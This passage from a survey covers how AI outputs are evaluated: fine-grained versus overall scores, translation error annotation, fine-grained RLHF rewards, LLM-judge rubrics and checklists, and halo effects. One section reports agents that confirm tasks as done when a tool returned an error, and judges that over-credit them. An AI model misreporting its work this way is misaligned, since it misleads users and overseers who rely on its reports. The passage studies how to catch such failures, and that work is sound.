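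A developer who keeps the six answers can count how often each kind of check fails. Han, Fan and colleagues (2026) did this on a much larger scale in *EvalMuse-40K*. They took 2,000 prompts from real users and had GPT-4 write 2,000 more, then used 20 image models to make about 40,000 pictures. GPT-4 split each prompt into elements, so "musician plays guitar, aerial shot" became the musician, the playing, the guitar and the aerial shot.

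Three annotators rated each picture's overall match to the prompt from 1 to 5 and marked whether each element was present. They also marked structural faults in people, animals and objects, and for people they recorded whether the fault was in the face, hands or limbs. They could flag a prompt that GPT-4 had split badly. A fourth person checked the work. Overall ratings differed by two points or more for about a quarter of pictures, and Han and colleagues collected more ratings for each of these, up to six in total.

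Scores by criterion showed that image models did relatively badly on counting, shapes and activities. This is far more useful to a developer than a low average, because it suggests what kind of training examples to look for.

The element labels can hide disagreement among annotators. *REVEALER* (2025), a later project on evaluating elements, averages the annotators' answers and counts an element as correct if the average is at least 0.5. If six annotators split three to three, the label is "correct" even though half of them disagreed. A developer would need the original votes to know which faults are clear-cut.

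### Error marks and ratings in translation

Translation researchers have compared the two approaches for many years. At WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, research groups and companies submit systems to a shared task, and people grade the translations. In direct assessment, the simplest grading method, a person gives each translation one number. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), experts instead mark each error and record its type and severity.

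Suppose a major error costs 5 points and a minor one costs 1. A translation with one major error and another with five minor ones both lose 5 points. The marked errors might show that the first reverses the instructions for taking a medicine, while the second is just clumsy.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) reports a large comparison of these methods. Annotators marked errors in the output of ten leading systems, including human translations, from English into German and from Chinese into English. Professionals and crowd workers also gave overall ratings on a seven-point scale. If professionals had only marked errors and crowd workers had only given ratings, any difference in the results could have come from either the method or the annotators' expertise. The study found that some automatic metrics can outperform crowd workers, so cheap human ratings aren't necessarily a safe standard.

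Experts can also miss errors or disagree about what counts as one, so some datasets have more than one set of marks for the same text. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) uses two MQM datasets, one with two independent rounds of marking and the other with three.

WMT has mostly moved to a compromise called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Annotators mark errors as major or minor without labeling their type, then give an overall score from 0 to 100. Kocmi and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that professional annotators used ESA for every language pair except two, which used full MQM. For its October 2026 conference, WMT (2026) chose a newer version, contrastive ESA, in which annotators see several translations of the same text side by side.

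In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) tested this version with professional translators working from English into Japanese. They first changed only the instructions and the scale, still showing one translation at a time. Annotators took longer (167 seconds per passage instead of 151) but marked more errors (3.5 instead of 2.8) and disagreed less about the scores. In a second experiment, with different annotators, the researchers varied how many translations appeared together. Disagreement in the table is the average gap between two annotators' scores on the 100-point scale.

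| Translations shown together | Seconds per passage | Disagreement | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing annotators three translations at once, which cut the time by 31% and lowered disagreement. It also made the ranking of systems slightly more stable when only part of the data was used. But annotators marked about a fifth fewer errors than when they saw one translation at a time. The researchers argue that finding a mistake in one translation helps people spot it in another, but the drop in marked errors doesn't fit that explanation very well. Perhaps annotators stopped marking trivial slips once they could see worse ones alongside. If they were missing real errors, though, part of the time was saved by making the diagnosis less complete.

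Even with three translations on the screen, two professionals' scores differed by an average of 17 points, about the width of a quality band in the instructions. The ranking is based only on the average overall score, not the error marks. The human translation ranked fifth when annotators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three.

### Does acting on the diagnosis help?

The most direct test is to train a system on separate scores and see whether it improves more than it does with one overall score. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model writes a whole answer and then gets one reward. Wu and colleagues gave it rewards at several points in the answer and, in one of their two experiments, used a separate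 reward model for each kind of error.

In their other experiment, they tried to make GPT-2, an old language model, less toxic. Perspective, an automatic tool, scored the text's toxicity from 0 to 1. The reward for each sentence was the score before that sentence minus the score after it. For example, a second sentence that raised the score from 0.1 to 0.7 got a reward of −0.6, and a third that lowered it to 0.6 got +0.1.

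These rewards sum to the starting score minus the final score. The ordinary reward was 1 minus the final score, so the two totals differ only by a constant. The sentence rewards also show where the problem is.

Rewarding each sentence made a large difference. Wu and colleagues had each model continue every test prompt four times and kept the most toxic continuation. The average toxicity of these continuations was 0.192 for the original model, 0.130 after training with one reward at the end, and 0.081 after training with sentence rewards. The text was also more fluent by an automatic measure. Perspective supplied both the training rewards and the final test scores, so the model may have learned some of that tool's quirks. Because toxicity was the only criterion, the experiment shows the value of identifying where a fault is but provides no evidence about scoring criteria separately.

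In the experiment with several criteria, workers marked three kinds of error in long answers to factual questions: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; false or unverifiable statements; and missing information. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on each kind and added up the rewards with adjustable weights. They report that the resulting model did better on all three kinds of error than one trained on people's overall preferences.

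The detailed labels cost no more to collect than overall preferences. Marking the errors in one answer and comparing four answers in pairs each took workers about six minutes per question and paid $1.65. Workers agreed more about the errors than about the overall preferences, though they often disagreed about exactly where an error began and ended.

This is good evidence that the changes helped when combined, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the criteria, because the two models also differed in how often they got a reward and in what people had labelled. Wu and colleagues also found that the reward models conflicted with one another, so reducing one kind of error could make it harder to reduce another.

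In a more recent and cleaner comparison, the VisionReward project, Xu and colleagues trained two versions of a video generator, each on about 5,000 pairs of videos, to make the better video in each pair more likely. For one version, they picked the better video by VisionReward's total score. For the other, they used a pair only if one video was at least as good as the other on every broad criterion. When they chose by total score, the "better" video was worse on at least one criterion in 1,456 of 5,270 pairs, or 28%.

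| Criterion | Before training | Pairs chosen by total score | Pairs chosen by every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | 1.733 | 1.697 | 1.766 |
| Amount of movement | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| Objects keep their shape | 0.653 | 0.741 | 0.721 |
| Overall | 4.303 | 4.515 | 4.573 |

Training on the total score raised the total but made videos match their prompts less well, which the total alone would not have shown. Choosing pairs by every criterion avoided that loss and gave a slightly higher total. The videos still moved less than before training, perhaps because many of the pairs were tied on movement, so the data didn't train the generator to preserve it.

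VisionReward both chose the training pairs and graded the results, so the videos could have scored higher on its questions without people liking them more. Xu and colleagues had people compare videos from generators trained with different evaluators, and the generator trained with VisionReward did best. But a fair test of the selection rule would have people compare the two versions in the table.

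### When an overall score is enough

An overall score is enough for many decisions if it ranks the options correctly. A developer picking the best of ten pictures to show a user, or deciding which of two finished models to release, doesn't need to know why the other options lost. HPSv2 agreed with people slightly more often than VisionReward on HPDv2, so switching to VisionReward's checklist would make rankings of similar pictures slightly less accurate.

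Detailed scores can also require more model calls or more human labels. Many evaluators of image elements ask a model about each element separately, so a prompt with ten elements needs ten calls instead of one. Han and colleagues avoided this by building an evaluator that scores every element in a single pass, but it first needed their large set of human labels. Fitting VisionReward's weights required 3 million answers.

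Once a team has a working checklist, though, it could fit the weights for a new group of users from a fairly small number of their overall preferences. VisionReward reached 77.6% on HPDv2 with only 200 pairs to fit the weights, and it stopped improving at about 4,000 pairs, with 81.3%.

The cost of the extra detail also depends on whether a model or a person does the grading. In 2023, Ye and colleagues reported that one evaluation cost $0.06 and took about two seconds with GPT-4, compared with $1.30 and more than four minutes for a person. At those prices, asking a model for three scores instead of one is unlikely to be too expensive, but paying professional translators to label every error might be.

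WMT ranks translation systems by overall quality and separately invites researchers to submit test suites, sets of texts that each target a particular problem. WMT's *Subtask: Machine Translation Test Suites* explains that serious flaws can get "hidden in the average" in a general evaluation. According to WMT, 2026 is the eighth year in a row for the test suites. A developer can use the ranking to see whether a system is competitive, and run test suites only for the kinds of text where a mistake would matter.

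## Do judges agree better with people when given finer criteria?

Naming the criteria, describing each score level or breaking a criterion into yes-or-no questions might make a judge more accurate. A fair test of this changes only the criteria and keeps the judge and the outputs the same, because a better judge could also raise accuracy.

Agreement on single criteria can differ from agreement on the final verdict. Suppose a checklist has five yes-or-no items, and a judge answers each one correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. When it applies the checklist to two responses, it gets all ten answers right only 35% of the time. But if one response truly passes five items and the other passes two, the better response gets more passes 97% of the time. If the other response truly passes four, that figure falls to 66%, with a tie in another 26% of cases. Unreliable answers can therefore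 produce a reliable verdict when one response is clearly better, but they may mislead a developer who reads them one by one. Real errors are probably not independent, since a judge that misreads a response may get several items wrong at once.

### From no criteria to a full rubric

Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2024) ran an early test in *Evaluating the Evaluator*. They used eight datasets in which people had scored texts on a total of 34 specific criteria, and gave each judge three prompts. The generic prompt asked only for the quality of the response from 1 to 5. The second named the criterion, such as "logicality", without defining it. The third also defined the criterion and described each score. For logicality, the descriptions ranged from a story full of absurdities at 1 to one that fits common sense completely at 5. The table shows how the judges' scores correlated with people's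 scores.

| Judge | Generic prompt | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.269 | 0.310 | 0.313 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.324 | 0.367 | 0.334 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

Average agreement with people across the six judges rose from 0.30 to 0.34 when the prompt named the criterion, and to 0.36 with the full rubric. The two small models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, gained most from the full rubric, while GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest judge, gained almost nothing and Phi-3 got worse. GPT-4 Turbo probably already interpreted words like "coherence" roughly as people do, so defining them added little.

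The full rubric's effect also varied with the kind of text. It raised the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.34 on one set of stories and from 0.35 to 0.39 on step-by-step reasoning, but by less than 0.01 on news summaries and not at all on conversations about set topics.

The generic prompt asked about overall quality, but its scores correlated surprisingly well with people's scores on a single criterion. GPT-4 Turbo's correlation was only 0.054 lower than when the prompt specified the criterion. On two datasets, the judges' average correlation was lower than that of perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model and uses no prompt. For FLASK's answers, perplexity had a correlation of 0.448 with people's scores, compared with 0.409 for the best prompt. So a judge can agree with people on a named criterion to some extent while making little use of the name.

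*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten newer judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated about 500 sentences for sentiment and about 500 for toxicity, and the paper compared their ratings with the average rating from 10 or 15 people. For sentiment, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was about 0.96 whether the prompt was short or long. For toxicity, it rose from 0.910 with the shortest prompt to 0.941 with the longest.

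Much of the gain on toxicity came from longer prompts that explained what each number meant on an awkward scale from −3 to 3. Without that explanation, judges tended to rate toxicity too high, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral". The longer prompts also included worked examples and a procedure to follow, so the finer criteria may not account for the whole gain.

In another test, the same ten models judged whether an answer to a very hard question was correct, with the right answer in front of them. Their accuracy averaged 96.5% and barely changed with the length of the prompt, but the kind of error changed considerably. Wrong answers that the judge accepted made up 81% of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52% with the longest. On 600 questions, that is a drop from roughly 17 wrong answers accepted to 11, with more right answers rejected. A developer who worries mainly about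 accepting wrong answers would want the longer prompt, even though overall accuracy is about the same. This test is weaker evidence of agreement with people, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff used the judges' own consensus as the reference wherever at least 90% of the judge set-ups agreed.

### Checklists

Checklists of yes-or-no questions, like VisionReward's for pictures, also exist for text. In CheckEval, an early one, Lee and colleagues broke criteria such as fluency into human-written questions and used the share of "yes" answers as the score. *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* (2026) builds on CheckEval because different AI models tend to agree when they use it. It calls the extra questions an "error buffer", since a judge that misreads one question is unlikely to misread all the related ones. The same effect produces the 97% in the example above.

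AI models can agree with each other but not with people, though, because they could all make the same mistake. *Towards a Reliable and Practical Eval Pipeline* therefore adds a step in which a model built from example judgements turns the answers into a verdict.

Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, tested checklists against human judgements. They had GPT-4o write checklists in six ways, varying their length and specificity. Eight judges, GPT-4o and seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, then evaluated the same outputs with and without the checklists. Each judge evaluated every case ten times. When the judges had no checklist, they wrote out their reasons before giving a verdict, so any benefit from checklists wouldn't simply come from the extra reasoning they require.

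On one dataset, LLMBar, which has 885 pairs of responses and a human choice for each, six of the eight judges did worst without a checklist. Using a checklist only when a judge's ten verdicts disagreed with one another made a statistically significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. GPT-4o gained with all six types of checklist, while four of the seven open models showed no significant gain with any, so the benefit didn't depend simply on how weak the judge was.

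The other dataset was InFoBench, with 250 responses that three experts had each scored from 1 to 5. Here selective use made no significant difference in any of the 48 combinations. Checklists may be less useful for scoring single responses, but this test could easily have missed a modest gain, because it had far fewer cases and the experts' scores correlated with each other at only 0.35 on the easier tasks and 0.52 on the harder ones.

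Furuhashi and colleagues also removed checklist items one at a time to see which ones helped a small judge, Qwen2.5-7B. In the LLMBar checklists that had made agreement worse, 42% of items were harmful, meaning that removing them improved agreement, though usually by very little. Yet more than 85% of the most harmful items looked reasonable to the researchers, and most of those overlapped with criteria that people had written.

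They suspect that the human scores were inconsistent. The judge may also have answered a reasonable question wrongly, or given a minor point as much influence as a major one. An item's effect may also depend on what else is on the checklist. In one task, which was to make an email asking for a day off more professional, asking whether the subject line was appropriate improved agreement in three of the checklists and worsened it in a fourth. Because the differences are so small, some of them are probably due to chance.

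### Who writes the criteria?

Criteria written for a single prompt can be much more specific than a general rubric, but a person or model has to write a new set each time. In a typical automatic method, described in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a model reads only the user's prompt, sketches what a strong answer should cover and how an answer might fail, and then writes four to seven questions that the judge uses to compare the responses.

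*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect of finer criteria, in a comparison of criteria written by the judges with criteria written by people. It uses 1,147 pairs of responses from existing datasets, each with a human preference. For every prompt, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the responses, and a senior reviewer merged the two lists into one rubric. Seven judges then chose the better response with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves and with the human rubric. The table shows how often their choices matched the human preference.

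| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Judges were 22 to 28 percentage points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. GPT-4o-mini, an old and cheap model, was far more accurate with a human rubric than Gemini 3 Pro was without one. Human rubrics narrowed the gap between judges, but GPT-4o-mini still trailed every other judge that had the same rubric.

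Most judges gained only a few points from writing their own rubric. Even that gain may not come from the criteria, because a judge without a rubric had to give its verdict without writing out any reasoning first.

These gains would be smaller on ordinary pairs, because a rubric is especially useful when appearances are misleading. Zhang and colleagues deliberately kept difficult cases in the benchmark, including many in which the worse response was at least one and a half times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone. That is why two judges without a rubric did clearly worse than a coin toss.

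The judges' own rubrics failed mainly because they left out important criteria. In one case, a user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric requires a response to notice the missing rate, avoid guessing and ask for it. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic, whatever rate the response assumes. So the judge preferred a response that assumed 3% and calculated an answer, while people preferred the one that asked. Some users might well prefer an estimate with a clearly stated assumption. But if asking matters to the user, checking the arithmetic more carefully won't make up for the missing criterion.

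Safety prompts show the same problem. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, accuracy on these pairs was only 25–29% using rubrics from three automatic methods, but about 90% using human rubrics. The automatic rubrics often didn't specify when a response should refuse, as the human rubrics did.

Longer lists of automatically generated criteria didn't improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini went from 48.0% with four sampled rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and asking models to revise their lists made little difference. Accuracy did rise with more human criteria. Gemini 3 Flash scored 58.0% with its own full rubric, 75.4% with only two human items per prompt, and 85.3% with eight.

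When Zhang and colleagues matched the lists item by item, five automatic methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. Between 54% and 76% of the automatic items matched nothing on the human list. The researchers call this a "hallucination rate", which is a little harsh, since an item can be sensible even if the annotators didn't think of it.

Furuhashi and colleagues found a larger overlap on InFoBench, where more than half of the items they compared appeared on both lists. The tasks probably explain some of the difference. One prompt asked for a letter of about 250 words, and GPT-4o turned that requirement directly into a checklist item. It is harder to infer that a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks, or that an honest answer to an impossible request should say it is impossible. Models seem fairly good at turning stated requirements into criteria and much worse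 at working out unstated ones.

### One criterion at a time, or all at once?

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch compared judging one criterion at a time with reading the whole rubric at once, with each criterion worded identically in both modes. Three fast, lower-priced models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) made 5,003 judgements in each mode on nine sets of human-labelled material, which the study calls panels. Two panels had yes-or-no criteria, and seven had mostly graded ones.

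The study also included two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, which return probabilities for the permitted answers and write no text. Their verdicts were the same in both sets of comparisons, so they serve as a fixed baseline. The language models' accuracy differed significantly from Jev's in 8 of 27 comparisons when they judged one criterion at a time and in 7 when they read the whole rubric. For the Decider, the figures were 13 and 14. Changing the mode therefore had little effect on how the language models compared with the decision models, although small gains and losses might not show up in these counts. The runs also took place eight days apart, and a provider could have updated a model in between.

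In both modes, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels on every panel with graded criteria. The table gives the results for one criterion at a time, averaged over the three language models and Jev. The measure is a version of κ that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The last column shows how well a single human rater agreed with the average of the others.

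| Panel | Judges with one another | Judges with human labels | One rater with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays (ELLIPSE) | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single turns in a dialogue (FED-Turn) | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Whole dialogues (FED-Dialogue) | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Assistants' replies (HelpSteer2) | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |
| Long answers (LFQA) | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Dialogue replies (USR, Topical-Chat) | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
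| Dialogue replies (USR, PersonaChat) | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Noisy human labels could explain some of this. If people's scores vary a lot, even a perfect judge can't match them closely, but judges that apply the rubric in the same consistent way can still match one another. On four of the six panels with several raters, the judges agreed with the labels better than a single rater agreed with the other raters.

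But the judges also share mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch found that in the cases where Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the errors had been independent. So agreement between two judges on a criterion is weaker evidence than it looks, and a checklist that makes models agree more may not make them more accurate.

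A detailed criterion can list everything to look for in an essay without saying how good the essay must be to earn a given score. On the essays, human raters gave 36% of their scores at levels 4 or 5 out of 5, while none of the language models gave more than about 4% at those levels. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions that weren't in the judges' text, perhaps about how much to forgive in a learner's writing.

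That explanation is incomplete. Nearly half of the essay labels fell halfway between two levels, and the researchers rounded them up, which makes the judges look stricter than they were. The Decider read the same text and, in one of its formats, matched the human score exactly 51.0% of the time, almost the same as a human rater's 51.4%. The three language models matched it 14–30% of the time. Nobody has explained why the Decider did so much better on the essays.

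Agreement on single criteria can also look better than it is. On HelpSteer2, a rule that always gave the same score was right 60% of the time, while all three language models were right only 39–55% of the time. Reporting this kind of baseline next to the judge's figures would make readers less likely to overestimate the judge's agreement with people.

*Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) describes a way to look for badly worded criteria. It has people and models apply the same checklist to research papers, revises the checklist based on their disagreements, and compares their ratings again. It measures agreement on each item and, separately, whether people and models rank the papers the same way by total score. A developer could do the same with a rubric for AI output, as long as the aim is to make the criteria clearer and not just easier for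 the model to match.

### Do judges follow the rubric?

Even a good list of criteria doesn't prevent aspect bias. The judges in *RubricBench* were wrong on at least 15% of pairs when given human-written rubrics. In one case, the rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that one response failed this requirement but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. In another, both responses met every criterion, so the judge picked a winner using a criterion of its own.

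Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether judges follow the descriptions of the scores or simply treat higher numbers as better. They kept the descriptions and reversed the numbers, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent". On a five-point scale, if a judge follows the rubric, subtracting its reversed score from 6 should give its original score.

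Judges don't always repeat their own scores, so the researchers also ran the normal rubric twice and calculated

deficit = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run

On a set of news summaries, Google's Gemma-4-31B gave the same score in 97.7% of cases when it repeated the normal rubric, but in only 80.8% when the scale was reversed, a drop of about 17 points. The drop was 25 points for GPT-4o-mini and 4 for GPT-5.4. Gemma and GPT-5.4 had almost the same raw agreement after reversal, at 80.8% and 81.9%. Reversal still affected Gemma far more, which is clear only from the repeated run, where GPT-5.4 was less consistent.

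The deficit exceeded the researchers' threshold of 2 points in 30 of the 35 pairings of seven judges with five datasets. One dataset, BiGGen Bench, describes each score level separately for every task. GPT-4o-mini had a deficit of 24 points there, so even task-specific criteria didn't make it follow the reversed scale reliably.

Reversed scales are unusual, and people would probably make mistakes with them too. The measure also counts a one-point difference as a full disagreement, so it doesn't show how often a judge scored in the wrong direction. The result is a reason to avoid unusual scales, but it doesn't show that judges ignore ordinary rubrics. Kim and colleagues suggest scoring in both directions and averaging, which makes the result depend less on the scale's direction without reducing agreement with people, but requires a second scoring pass.

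*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that a program given only the rubric's text, without the response, could predict the judge's verdicts better than chance. This could happen even with a good judge, because some criteria are harder to meet and most responses would fail them. It would be more worrying if the wording predicted the judge's verdicts much better than it predicted people's. The study doesn't claim that the wording causes the verdicts.

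### Agents that only sound successful

This problem is harder when judges evaluate AI agents, which act through software tools. An agent might identify a customer, explain its plan and politely confirm a booking, even though the booking system returned an error. A judge that gives too much weight to the polite confirmation will mark the failed task as a success.

Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, tried to write a better rubric for such cases. Their method, RubricForge, starts with records of agents' work and the true outcome of each task. A model repeatedly revises the rubric so that the judge's verdicts match those outcomes more often. The researchers then freeze the rubric and test it on new tasks, using the same 7-billion-parameter model as the judge throughout. They compare the judge's verdicts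 with those of a program that checks the result, so the test doesn't measure agreement with people.

On customer-service tasks, the share of failures that the judge passed fell from 17.3% with a generic rubric to 11.5% with the new one. This is a reduction of one third, though the researchers describe it as roughly half. The difference is three records, which the judge got right with the new rubric but not with the generic one. The improvement in overall agreement wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.248).

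On online shopping tasks, which have graded outcomes, the new rubric ranked the results slightly better than the generic one, with a correlation of 0.41 instead of 0.37, but its scores were slightly further from the true ones. The idea is sensible, because passing a broken agent often does more harm than rejecting a working one, but three cases aren't much evidence that it works.

A rubric can help here only if the record contains the evidence. If the record includes the error message, a criterion can direct the judge to look for it and ignore the polite confirmation. If the tool reported success but the database never changed, the record doesn't show the failure, and someone has to check the database. Similarly, for facts in ordinary text, "Is every date correct?" is a clear question, but a judge without the correct dates needs a source or a reference answer more than a finer criterion.

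### What the extra detail costs

In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, asking about each criterion separately raised the bill by much less than it raised the number of requests. For the 5,003 judgements, GPT-5.6 Luna cost about $1.80 when asked about one criterion at a time and $1.00 when given whole rubrics. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost about $20 for the first method and $11 for the second. DeepSeek's bill differed by only about a fifth, though changes in which companies handled its requests affected the price.

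Jev did the same work for six cents. It was significantly less accurate than a language model in only 4 of the 27 comparisons when the language models judged one criterion at a time, and in 3 when they were given the whole rubric. Someone who mainly wants cheap scores on many criteria might therefore save more by switching judges than by changing whether the judge gets the criteria one at a time or all together.

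Having people write the criteria is expensive. Two annotators and a reviewer for every prompt may be affordable for a benchmark, because developers can reuse the same criteria to test many models. It is impractical for a live chatbot that gets a new question every second.

As a compromise, people can choose the broad criteria and a model can turn them into specific questions. When Zhang and colleagues tested CheckEval this way, it recovered 54% of the human criteria, more than any fully automatic method. But DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the right response only 53.8% of the time when judging with CheckEval, compared with 57.8% with OpenRubric, which recovered fewer of the human criteria.

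## Are scores on separate criteria really separate?

Separate scores help a developer find a fault only if each score depends on its own criterion alone. Suppose a judge gives an answer 2 out of 5 on each of accuracy, clarity and completeness. The answer may have three faults, or it may have one bad factual error that lowered all three scores. A developer who sees only the scores can't tell which, and might work on clarity when only the factual error needs fixing.

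### Halo in human ratings

Psychologists found this problem in people's ratings long before there were AI judges. Thorndike (1920) discussed ratings of army officers by their superiors, who were emphatically instructed to judge physical qualities, intelligence, leadership and character independently of one another. The ratings were correlated anyway. Thorndike suggested that raters thought of an officer as generally good or generally inferior, and that this feeling, which he compared to a halo around the whole person, coloured their judgement of each quality.

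Saal (1980) writes that a halo is expected to produce relatively high correlations between qualities that are supposed to be different. According to *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Cooper widened the definition in 1981 to cover any correlation between two independent attributes. Such a correlation is easy to calculate, but real qualities are rarely independent. Intelligence may make an officer a better leader, and a writer who checks facts may also check spelling. Ratings of these qualities should correlate even if the rater has no general impression.

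Solomonson and Lance (1997), in *Examination of the relationship between true halo and halo error*, distinguish the two causes of correlated scores. True halo is the actual correlation between the qualities, and halo error is the effect of the rater's general impression. They found no relationship between the two in ratings of job performance. So even if we knew the actual correlation between two qualities, we couldn't infer from it how much the rater's impression had added.

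A simple model shows why the correlation alone isn't enough. Suppose each score is the true quality on that criterion plus a general impression that affects every criterion equally. Let the true qualities have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, and let the impression have a variance of v and be unrelated to them. Then

correlation between two scores = (ρ + v) / (1 + v)

The scores correlate at 0.6 both when ρ is 0.6 and v is 0, so there is no halo error, and when ρ is 0.2 and v is 1, so the impression varies as much as the qualities do.

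An experiment can separate these cases by changing the impression while keeping the criterion the same. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* describes a test in which a language model rates one attribute of something on a seven-point scale, with or without a positive or negative description of an unrelated attribute. If a positive description raises the rating or a negative one lowers it, the model shows a halo effect.

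### Five criteria or one?

Some AI judges' scores for separate criteria are so closely correlated that they are effectively one score. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer and colleagues compared four judges' scores for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style on Arena-Hard-Auto. Averaged over the judges, the rank correlation was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria, even though the prompt explicitly forbade mixing criteria and gave the example that completeness is irrelevant when judging correctness. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, meaning that the judges fail to distinguish criteria with different meanings.

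Some of that correlation is surely real. The models tested ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. Answers from OPT-125M are likely to be wrong, incomplete and badly written, so a perfect judge would give them low scores on all three criteria. Feuer and colleagues also don't make clear whether they correlated scores for individual answers or averages for whole models. Correlations above 0.93 would be much less surprising for averages, where random errors tend to cancel out.

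High correlations matter for anyone who averages the criteria. If k scores each have a variance of s² and every pair has a correlation of r, their average has a variance of

s² × (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

The average of n independent scores has a variance of s² / n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For five criteria with r = 0.93, the effective number of independent scores, n, is 5 / 4.72, or about 1.06, so the average of the five scores is almost as noisy as a single score. If r were 0.5, n would be 1.67.

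This treats everything the scores share as noise. If the scores are correlated because good answers are good in several ways, the shared part is real quality, and the average measures it well. The right value of r is therefore the correlation between the judge's errors, which is probably well below 0.93.

But a developer looking for weaknesses needs the differences between scores, and for that purpose even a true correlation is a nuisance. Suppose a judge is so consistent that 95% of the variance in each score would repeat if it scored the same outputs again. If two scores have equal variances and their random errors are independent, the share of the variance in the gap between them that would repeat is

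(0.95 − r) / (1 − r)

When the correlation (r) between accuracy and clarity scores is 0.5, 90% of the variation in the gap between them is reliable. When r is 0.93, only 29% is reliable and the rest is random, even though each score is very consistent on its own.

### Damaging one criterion

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, avoided the problem of true halo by damaging texts in known ways. They made 18 altered versions of each of 1,000 short texts, such as news summaries and paraphrases. Each alteration targeted one criterion, along with any broader criterion that includes it. For example, misspelled words should lower the score for grammar but not for informativeness. GPT-4 produced most of the alterations, and 40 annotators judged a sample to check which criteria each kind of alteration should affect.

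GPT-3.5 then scored the original and altered texts on 11 criteria, one criterion per prompt. The table shows how far its average scores fell on a five-point scale for three of the alterations.

| Alteration | Grammar | Fluency | Coherence | Agreement with the source | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 3.27 | 1.16 | 1.22 | 0.61 |
| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
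| Sentences in a different order | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

In one of the summaries, a man called Brian thinks other brands of tablet are better than Apple. In the altered version, he thinks Apple is the best and Samsung should be avoided. The new sentence is grammatical, yet alterations like this lowered the grammar score by nearly 2.8 points on average. The annotators thought that changing the order of the sentences should affect coherence, but GPT-3.5 hardly lowered the coherence score.

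GPT-4 was better at lowering the scores that should fall, but worse at leaving the others alone. On a separate set of news summaries, its scores agreed with people's better than GPT-3.5's did, with an average correlation of 0.63 compared with 0.52, but it seemed to confuse the criteria even more. Prometheus, a judge trained on named criteria, did worst in the alteration test both at lowering the right scores and at leaving the others alone. So the judge that agrees best with people doesn't necessarily give the most separate scores.

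Better instructions made little difference. When Hu and colleagues told the judges to rely only on the given criterion, the improvements were slight and unstable. Detailed definitions made GPT-3.5's scores on different criteria less alike, but damaging a text on one criterion still lowered its scores on unrelated ones. GPT-3.5 reacted strongly to bad grammar and contradictions even when they removed the criterion from the prompt. They suggest that the model evaluates text this way by default, whatever criterion it has been given.

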